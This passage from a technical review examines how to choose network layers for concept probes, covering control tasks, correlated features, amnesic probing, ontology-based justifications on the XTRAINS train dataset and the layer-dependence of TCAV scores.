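The first layer has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. Since many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, a probe on that layer could gain 0.6 points of accuracy by memorising words. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

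The table also supports keeping mapping networks small. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to ten, the size the Lisbon group uses, lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12. Dropout, a popular way to constrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

Selectivity is a less reliable way to choose a layer, because a layer can represent parts of speech perfectly and also make words easy to recognise, which raises control accuracy and lowers selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had a similar problem with a method that gets labels by prompting the model. The method scored about 74% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective one tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its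 control label never changes, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

A more direct test is to keep the words in the training and test sets separate, as Diera and Scherp did with their word pairs, so that memorised labels don't help. Researchers can also measure description length, which Fayyaz and colleagues used to compare layers. A probe that has to memorise words needs many examples before it predicts well, which lengthens the description even if the probe's final accuracy is high. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) presents this measure as an alternative to control tasks that doesn't require tuning the probe.

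Control tasks need adapting for pictures. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as random labels for inputs, but the labels also have to follow a pattern that a probe could learn. If every picture gets its own random label, even a huge probe will score about 50% on new pictures. The random-label check in *What are They Thinking?* has a similar weakness. The paper trained probes on random labels and tested them on the true ones, where any probe should score about 50%, however much it can memorise. The check can expose a mistake in handling the data, but not a probe that is too flexible.

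*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this shortcut, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 ROC AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

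The same approach would work for the trains. Trains with more wagons are more likely to include an empty one, so an EmptyWagon detector might partly rely on the number of wagons. The builder can shuffle the EmptyWagon labels among trains with the same number of wagons and retrain the detector. If it scores as well on new pictures with labels shuffled the same way, the number of wagons could explain the original result.

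Reducing the number of inputs also limits what a probe can learn, but it can change which layer looks best. *What are They Thinking?* compressed the activations of Llama-3-8B before training its probes for ambition. With 80 inputs, accuracy was 82% at layer 1 and 80% at layer 15. With all 4,096, it was 81% at layer 1 and 91% at layer 15. The compression kept the directions in which activations varied most, so it may have discarded directions that mattered for ambition at layer 15.

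A probe can also be too simple. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt position still included the queen. The network rebuilt the position from those numbers, so they must still have contained the information. A probe with hidden layers detected the queen much better.

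### Probes that read a correlated feature

Horses in photographs often stand in pastures, so a probe can score well on "horse" by detecting grass. A control task with random labels won't reveal this, because horses and grass really do appear together in the photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a probe could be without learning the concept.

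The experiment used one late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object. For each object, an ordinary linear probe trained on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. This probe then ran on other pictures without the object until it had made 50 false detections. A second probe trained on those 50 pictures, labelled as if they contained the object, and on ordinary pictures without it. The second probe never trained on a picture of the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe.

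The two probes also had similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features. Some of the overlap may instead come from features of the concept itself, because a picture that a probe mistakes for a horse might show a mule, which shares many of the features that make a horse recognisable.

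Their second test avoids this problem. They kept the objects in the test pictures but replaced the backgrounds with random ones, and the ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The edited pictures look unnatural, which could itself push a probe's scores past its threshold and lower its accuracy. The drop may therefore overstate how much the probes relied on backgrounds, but the editing alone is unlikely to explain a fall almost to chance. Maps of the evidence behind individual detections also showed that the probe for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

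Changes to the probe helped only a little. Averaging each channel over the grid raised accuracy to 85% on ordinary pictures and 57% on those with new backgrounds. A version trained to match the outlines of objects reached 61% on new backgrounds, the best result, but only 73% on ordinary pictures. Choosing by accuracy on ordinary pictures would therefore have meant rejecting this version.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that probes on late layers are more accurate but match the intended concept less well. Moving activations along the "dog" direction in their chosen layer raised the scores of dog breeds in about 70% of cases, but in several other late layers the breeds didn't stand out. But they measured accuracy on new backgrounds in only one layer, and they say that how this match varies between layers needs further study.

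The remedy is to test on examples in which the correlated feature doesn't predict the concept. Suppose 80% of trains with an empty wagon are long, compared with 20% of the others. A detector that responds only to length is 80% accurate on a test set where half the trains have an empty wagon. Its accuracy falls to 50% if the test set has equal numbers of trains in four groups: long and short trains with an empty wagon, and long and short trains without one. The builder can then use the lowest accuracy among the four groups to guide the choice of layer. A layer with 91% accuracy overall and 85% in its worst group is usually a safer input than one with 93% overall and 62% in its worst group.

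This is easy with XTRAINS, where every picture has 39 labels, but with photographs someone has to suspect the right feature and then label it. *What are They Thinking?* tried to prevent the problem by generating its examples in pairs with the same sentence pattern, one with the concept and one without. It acknowledges that subtler patterns may still reveal the label.

The grey-square test by de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite is more encouraging, since 94% of the maps made sense by eye. For example, a freight-train detector changed its output only when the square covered one of the two freight wagons that made the train qualify as a freight train.

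Backgrounds were unlikely to mislead these detectors, because the generator places each train against a random fragment of a photograph. A correlated feature on the train itself is harder to rule out. Covering a wagon hides its length, walls and contents together, so the map shows where the detector responds but not which property it responds to. On a train with one loaded wagon, a detector that responded to any shape inside a wagon could produce the same map as a true passenger-car detector. Repainting the circle as a hexagon would distinguish the two. Comparing maps from several layers would also help, since the original test used only the dense part of each network.

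### Concepts the main network doesn't use

A probe can read a concept correctly from a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on it. To find out, researchers can remove the concept from the activations and see whether the main network's output changes. Pálsson and Björnsson credit the name for this method, amnesic probing, to Elazar and colleagues, who removed concepts by repeated projection:

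1. Train a linear probe for the concept on one layer's activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation vector, using the same formula as in Henry's erasure experiments.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until probes do no better than chance.
4. Run the rest of the main network on the altered activations and measure how its output changes.

The repetition is needed because a layer can hold the same information in several directions. If two activations both indicate an empty wagon and the first probe relies on only one, removing that probe's direction leaves the other activation intact.

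Neither result is conclusive. If the output doesn't change, the network may still be using the concept in a form that linear probes can't detect. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, Elazar and colleagues found that later layers could recover some of the removed information. The removal may also come too late. If ResNet-18 has already used EmptyWagon to compute EmptyTrain by layer 20, erasing EmptyWagon there should make little difference, but erasing it at layer 14 might change the output.

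If the output does change, the removal may have damaged something else. Pálsson and Björnsson cite work by Kumar and colleagues showing that removal guided by a probe can destroy other features the network needs, because the probe relies partly on them. If a probe for "horse" also responds to grass, removing what it detects would remove information about grass too. Removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for how much the output changes when any directions are removed.

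*Psychological Concept Neurons* used a probe to identify, from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which of five personality traits a questionnaire statement describes. The probe was most accurate at layer 16. Setting that layer's neurons for one trait to very high values and those for another to very low values changed the probe's prediction to the intended trait in up to about 80% of cases. But when the model had to name the trait itself, changing layer 16 alone almost never produced the intended answer. Changing neurons throughout the model did so in up to about half of cases, depending on the trait.

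The altered neurons add directly to the vector that the probe reads, so the effect on the probe is partly built in. The weak effect on the model's answer is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the model doesn't use layer 16, because other layers still carried information about the original trait and could have outweighed the change. The study also used only 60 statements, and accuracy barely changed after about the first fifth of the model, so layer 16 may have had the highest accuracy by chance.

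Playing strength in chess is another way to measure how much a network depends on a concept. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates positions with a small neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson retrained this network six times, each time leaving out all training positions that contained one concept. Each version played 9,000 games against the regular one. The table shows how many points each version lost on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale for chess.

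| Concept left out of training | Fall in playing strength |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

They also trained probes for the same concepts on the second layer of the regular network. Probe accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair reduced playing strength twice as much as losing the knight pair. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy and lost strength had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the kind of probe.

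The drop in probe accuracy from the regular network to the retrained one was a better predictor. Its correlation with lost strength was between 0.83 and 0.92. Subtracting the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network, a common baseline, made little difference.

Six concepts are too few to settle how closely accuracy and importance are related. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and the gap between 0.73 and 0.92 could easily be chance. Lost playing strength is also an imperfect measure of how much the network uses a concept, because a rare concept affects few games even if the network relies on it whenever it comes up. Leaving positions out of training can also cause other damage, as when the version trained without knight-pair positions overvalued the second knight. Still, the bishop pair and the knight pair are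 a clear example of two concepts that are about equally easy to read but differ in how much they matter.

### Choosing a layer for a purpose

Someone who only wants to know whether a train has an empty wagon doesn't need to show that the main network uses that information, and it doesn't matter if the probe computes part of the concept itself. The probe has to work reliably on new pictures, including those where the usual correlations don't hold. If it will face a different kind of input from its training examples, the layer should be chosen by testing on that kind of input, since middle layers generalised better than late ones in the experiments by Mallen and colleagues.

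A claim about how the network reached its output needs more evidence. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe their justifications as plausible accounts that don't necessarily show how a network arrives at its result. To test whether the TypeA network recognises some trains by identifying them as EmptyTrains, a builder could erase EmptyTrain at the layer where it is easiest to read. If it does, the network should stop classifying empty trains as TypeA but still recognise war trains, which qualify for a different reason. If it fails on both, the erasure has probably damaged something they share. If it still recognises both, the builder should try earlier layers before concluding that the network doesn't use the concept.

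## How detection errors turn into wrong explanations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite explain a main network's output by passing the detected concepts to a reasoner, a program that works out what follows logically from an ontology. The reasoner treats every fact it receives as true, so a wrong detection can leave an output unexplained or produce a false explanation.

### From detected concepts to a justification

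Each detector adds one fact about the picture to the ontology. If the LongTrain detector's output is above its threshold, the fact is "this train is a LongTrain", and otherwise it is "this train is not a LongTrain". Call the ontology O, the added facts A′ and the main network's output φ. A justification is a set J of statements taken from O and A′ for which

J ⊨ φ, and no smaller set J′ ⊂ J has J′ ⊨ φ

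where ⊨ means "logically entails". The second condition keeps out statements that the conclusion doesn't need.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite illustrate this with a picture that the TypeB network classifies correctly. The ontology and the output alone imply only that the train is a PassengerTrain or a LongFreightTrain. The detectors then find LongTrain and FreightTrain but not PassengerTrain, and the reasoner returns four statements:

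1. This train is a LongTrain.
2. This train is a FreightTrain.
3. A LongFreightTrain is a train that is both a LongTrain and a FreightTrain.
4. A TypeB train is a PassengerTrain or a LongFreightTrain.

If any one of these is removed, TypeB no longer follows. The conclusion doesn't depend on the train not being a PassengerTrain, so that fact doesn't appear.

Some pictures have more than one justification. A train with a circle in a long wagon and hexagons in two others is both a PassengerTrain and a LongFreightTrain, so the reasoner also returns a shorter justification from the PassengerTrain fact and statement 4.

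### What one wrong detection does

The table shows what happens to the long freight train when detectors make mistakes. In every row, the main network correctly outputs TypeB.

| PassengerTrain detected? | LongTrain detected? | FreightTrain detected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The correct justification |
| No | No | Yes | No justification |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The correct justification and a false one |
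| Yes | No | Yes | Only a false justification |

In the second row, the LongTrain detector misses a long train. The detectors' outputs then imply that the train is neither a PassengerTrain nor a LongFreightTrain, so the ontology entails that it isn't TypeB. Only the detector is wrong, but a reader might suspect the main network, because the same result would appear if the detectors were right and the main network had wrongly classified the train as TypeB.

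A false detection of PassengerTrain is harder to notice. The resulting explanation is that the train is TypeB because it is a passenger train. The logic is valid and the conclusion is true, but the reason is false. The mistake doesn't contradict the ontology, which allows a train to be a PassengerTrain, a LongTrain and a FreightTrain at once.

### How often the justifications were correct

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for justifications for 1,000 pictures per main network, all showing trains of that network's type. They used the four detectors per network whose inputs Input Reduce had selected. A justification counted as correct if it used only concepts that the detectors had got right.

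| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeA | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TypeB | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| TypeC | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

At least one correct justification was available for 99.8% of the TypeA pictures, 96.3% of the TypeB pictures and 99.5% of the TypeC pictures. But when the reasoner returns both a correct and an incorrect justification, the user cannot tell them apart without looking at the picture.

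The TypeB result is better than the detector accuracies suggest. If the errors of the PassengerTrain, LongTrain and FreightTrain detectors were independent, all three would be right on

0.9433 × 0.9701 × 0.9493 = 0.869

or 86.9% of pictures, but all justifications were correct for 94.2%. One reason is that many detection errors don't affect the justification. The next table uses the same three accuracies, and assumes that each detector errs equally often whether or not its concept is present.

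| Kind of TypeB train | Example | Chance that all justifications are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Long freight train only | Three wagons with hexagons | 86.9% |
| Passenger train that is long but not a freight train | Three wagons with circles | 89.7% |
| Passenger train only | Two short wagons with circles | 94.2% |
| Passenger train and long freight train | A long wagon with a circle and two wagons with hexagons | 99.6% |

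Only the long freight train requires all three detectors to be right. For two short wagons with circles, falsely detecting LongTrain matters only if the FreightTrain detector also fires. For the last kind of train, the other justification still holds if the PassengerTrain detector misses. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of trains in the 1,000 pictures.

The errors may also fall on the same pictures, because all the detectors read the same main network. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, all three detectors would be right on 94.3% of pictures, the accuracy of the weakest one. The accuracies come from test sets in which half the pictures had the concept, but the justification test used only TypeB trains, so the error rates may have been different there.

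Multiplying the accuracies can also give too high an estimate. The four TypeA detectors averaged 97.7% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the four TypeB detectors, and the product of the TypeA accuracies is 90.8%. Yet the TypeA network had the lowest share of pictures with only correct justifications.

The most likely source of the wrong justifications is the freight-wagon detector, which at 92.6% was the least accurate of the twelve. If it misses a freight wagon on a war train, the reasoner receives the facts that the train has a double-walled wagon, has no freight wagon and isn't an EmptyTrain. If the ontology also states that every loaded wagon is a freight wagon or a passenger car, the reasoner can conclude that the train has a passenger car, and is therefore a WarTrain and TypeA. This false justification would appear beside the correct one from the WarTrain detector, which fits the 14.3%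 of pictures with some correct justifications. To account for all of these pictures, the freight-wagon detector would have to have failed about twice as often on them as in its own test. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite don't break the errors down by concept, so this explanation is a guess.

### Correct facts and the network's own reasons

These percentages measure whether a justification is true of the train, not whether the main network used the same reasons. The main network might not use a concept even if a detector can read it from the activations. A reasoner given the dataset's labels instead of detections would always return correct justifications without using the main network's activations.

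De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite claim only that their justifications are plausible, and compare them to the explanations people give when asked about a choice they made without much thought. They also point out that the justification depends on the ontology, just as one can describe the same geometric figure in Cartesian or polar coordinates. This is a reasonable defence of a useful explanation, but it lowers the standard the explanation has to meet. If a justification only has to be plausible, its main weakness is false facts, so detector accuracy matters even more.

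### Adding or removing facts

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite name three ways to handle detection errors but leave these methods for other work. Abduction adds the fewest missing facts needed to justify the output. Belief revision removes the fewest facts needed to restore consistency. Paraconsistent reasoning works with contradictory facts without concluding that everything is true.

Abduction could help with the missed LongTrain if the builder leaves out undetected concepts instead of adding them as negative facts. The only remaining fact is then that the train is a FreightTrain, and adding either LongTrain or PassengerTrain makes TypeB follow. Both repairs add one fact, so counting additions can't separate the true reason from the false one. The detectors' outputs might help. If LongTrain scored 0.45 and PassengerTrain 0.03, LongTrain would be the better choice.

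When negative facts are included, the TypeB output contradicts the detections. Belief revision has the same problem, because removing either "not a LongTrain" or "not a PassengerTrain" restores consistency. A repaired justification is weaker evidence than an ordinary one, because the program changed a fact to fit a conclusion that was already set.

Neither repair corrects the false PassengerTrain detection. The output has a justification and the facts are consistent, so nothing triggers a repair. Better detectors are the only remedy here.

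A more drastic alternative is to build the concepts into the network. Patronilo (2025), in *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies*, trains a new network whose first part identifies the concepts and whose second part uses them to solve the task. This removes the need to choose which activations to read and the need for concept labels during training. But it can't explain a network that is already in use.

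### Ranking justifications by probability

In the RevelioNN library, Agafonov and Ponomarev keep the detectors' probabilities and pass them to BUNDLE, a reasoner in which each statement has a probability of being true. The library uses these probabilities to calculate a degree of confidence for each justification and lists those with the highest confidence first. If a concept isn't detected, the library adds its opposite, such as "NotStar".

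Their example comes from SCDB, a dataset of geometric shapes. The mapping network detects a star and an ellipse in a picture. The ontology classes a picture with both as EllStar, and every EllStar belongs to C1, the class the main network had output.

For the long freight train, ranking justifications by confidence would sometimes put the correct one first. Suppose the detectors output 0.9 for LongTrain, 0.8 for FreightTrain and, wrongly, 0.6 for PassengerTrain. If the facts are independent and the ontology's statements are certain, the correct justification has a confidence of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the false one has 0.6. But multiplying probabilities favours justifications with fewer facts. If the PassengerTrain detector output 0.75 instead, the false justification would rank first, even though its one fact is less certain than either fact in the correct one.

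The ranking also depends on whether the probabilities are accurate. A detector that reads a poor layer may still output 0.95 for many wrong answers, especially if it has overfitted. Before relying on the ranking, a builder should check that about 95% of the detections scored 0.95 are correct.

### Theories learned from detected concepts

A justification requires an ontology that already defines the main network's output. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, instead learn a definition from the detected concepts. For each picture, their method records the concepts that the mapping networks detect and the main network's output. An induction program then searches for a rule that predicts the output from the concepts.

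Fulde (2023), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, a seminar review with the same title as the paper, describes the experiments on the trains. Ferreira and colleagues trained detectors for 11 concepts and kept only those with an accuracy of at least 90%. The induction program used 3,000 pictures and favoured short rules. Over 20 repetitions, the most common results were:

- TypeA: WarTrain or EmptyTrain
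- TypeB: FreightTrain and LongTrain, or PassengerTrain and not EmptyTrain
- TypeC: MixedTrain or RuralTrain

The rules for TypeA and TypeC match the ontology exactly. Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* that the rules' fidelity averaged 99.7% for TypeA, 98.7% for TypeB and 99.3% for TypeC. Fidelity is the share of test pictures on which a rule applied to the detected concepts agrees with the main network.

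The "not EmptyTrain" in the TypeB rule is odd, because no passenger train is empty. With correct facts, the condition would change nothing, and a program that favours short rules should drop it. It makes a difference only if the PassengerTrain detector sometimes fires on empty trains. The main network doesn't classify those trains as TypeB, so excluding them makes the rule fit better. In that case, part of the rule describes a fault in the detector, although it appears to describe the main network.

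Rules built from smaller details were less reliable. When Ferreira and colleagues used only concepts about wagons, the TypeA rule amounted to "a passenger car and a double-walled wagon, or neither passenger cars nor freight wagons". Its fidelity averaged 94.6% with a spread of about 10 points, which suggests that a few runs had much lower fidelity. The rule depends on freight wagons, which were the hardest of the four selected concepts to detect in the earlier TypeA network.

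Less accurate detectors lead to worse rules. Ferreira and colleagues trained the detectors on between 50 and 1,200 pictures and found a correlation of 0.82 between the detectors' average accuracy and the fidelity of the rules. They varied the amount of training data, not the activations given to the detectors. Fulde criticises them for not also testing how the choice of activations affects detector accuracy.

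The 90% cut-off could make a poor choice of layer especially harmful. PassengerTrain was 94.9% accurate in the earlier tests on the TypeB network, so a layer that lowered its accuracy by five points would exclude it. The induction program would then have to describe TypeB without it. It might use "FreightTrain and LongTrain", which leaves out every passenger train that isn't also a long freight train, or build a clumsier rule from the remaining concepts. Fidelity fell considerably when Ferreira and colleagues gave the program random sets of five concepts, many of which weren't enough to define the train types.

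### When a weak detector looks like an unused concept

In another experiment, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the rules reflect the main network or just the dataset. They added four traffic signals to each train picture, two at the top and two at the bottom. Whenever a top signal was on, at least one bottom signal was on too, and vice versa. A main network whose task was to detect whether any signal was on could therefore use either pair alone.

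Ferreira and colleagues trained 50 such networks. When the induction program used the dataset's labels as facts, it always produced the same rule, based on the bottom signals. When it used detected concepts instead, it produced a rule based on the top signals for 22% of the networks and on the bottom signals for 42%. They conclude that the mapping networks are needed to reflect what each main network learned.

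The variation is good evidence that the rules contain information about individual networks, but it doesn't confirm the rule for any one of them. Suppose a network uses only the top signals. If the detectors read an early layer, they may find all four signals, because that layer still contains information about the bottom ones, and the induction program could then choose the bottom pair. Alternatively, the detectors for the top signals might read an unsuitable layer and fall below 90%, which would also favour the bottom pair. In both cases the rule would fit the outputs but misidentify which signals the network uses.

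In the trust comparison by Smirnov and colleagues, a poor input set could similarly make a main network look less trustworthy than it is.

No published experiment appears to vary the input set and then measure the correctness of justifications or induced rules. The link between a poor choice of activations and errors in these explanations is inferred from two findings, that the input set affects detector accuracy and that detector errors affect explanations. A simple test on the trains would be to train the TypeB detectors on each layer in turn and count the correct justifications for the same 1,000 pictures.

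### Sensitivity scores that change with the layer

The choice of layer affects TCAV scores, the concept-sensitivity scores introduced by Kim and colleagues, more directly than it affects justifications. A justification depends on the layer only through the facts, so two layers whose detectors give the same outputs lead to the same justification. A TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which ∇h(a) · v is positive, where v is the concept's direction and ∇h(a) describes how the class score responds to small changes in the layer's activations a. The score therefore also depends on what the later layers do with those activations.

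In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that two layers can give opposite answers even when the concept is easy to detect in both. On Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes, linear classifiers detected the shape concepts with over 93% accuracy in every layer tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the score at one layer implied that a cross makes the class more likely, and the score at the next implied the opposite. Crosses aren't part of the definition of the class, so the first answer is probably the misleading one.

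The same thing happened with photographs. In a ResNet-50, classifiers for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. A late layer's scores suggested that stripes make the network more likely to answer "tiger" or "leopard", while earlier layers' scores suggested that stripes have no effect on these classes. Someone who tested only one layer could have reached either conclusion, and they could not have detected the problem from the classifier's accuracy.

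A direction in one layer usually has no exact counterpart in the next. Suppose the next layer applies ReLU to an activation. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −5 changes nothing. Because the activation varies between pictures, so does the effect, and no single direction in the later layer can reproduce it for all of them. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match is possible only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats along the concept's direction. They suspect that directions in different layers represent different components of the same concept.

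To measure how often layers disagree, they compare each score with the average score for random directions and calculate

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

Consistency is 1 if all the layers are on the same side, 0.5 if three out of four are, and 0 if they split evenly.

| Main network's data | Average consistency | Pairs of concept and class at 0.5 or below | Pairs at 0 |
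|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 0.841 | 23% | 5.5% |
| Photographs | 0.868 | 14% | 2.1% |

The layers broadly agree for most concept-class pairs. But for roughly one pair in seven on photographs, and nearly one in four on Elements, at least a quarter of the layers contradict the rest. A score from a single layer is therefore not enough to settle whether a concept helps or hurts a class.

Some misleading scores come from the detector. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes, and the classifier for "red" partly responded to triangles. As a result, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour. The main network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red.

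Medical pictures are a harder test of this kind of explanation than the trains. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and then looked for concepts that doctors use, such as irregular streaks. The classifiers for these concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random pictures as negative examples, and 60–75% accurate with pictures in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent. Classifiers for irrelevant features, such as a ruler in the picture, were 80–90% accurate. If a justification needed three medical concepts, and each detector were right 70% of the time with independent errors, all three would be correct for only 34% of pictures.

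*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the usual way to make TCAV scores more stable, which is to repeat the calculation with different random pictures and average the results. This reduces the noise from the choice of pictures, but every repetition uses the same layer, so averaging doesn't remove differences between layers.

*GCAV* (2025) makes a concept's direction consistent across layers. In GoogleNet, an image classifier, the original scores varied widely from layer to layer, and at one layer every concept tested scored highly for "zebra". The new scores were much steadier, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If one layer uses stripes and another doesn't, a single consistent score would hide that difference.

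Nicolson and colleagues recommend calculating the direction and the score at several layers. If the results agree across layers, the conclusion doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of layer. If they disagree, the builder should report each layer's score, because an average could suggest that a concept has no effect when it has opposite effects at different layers.
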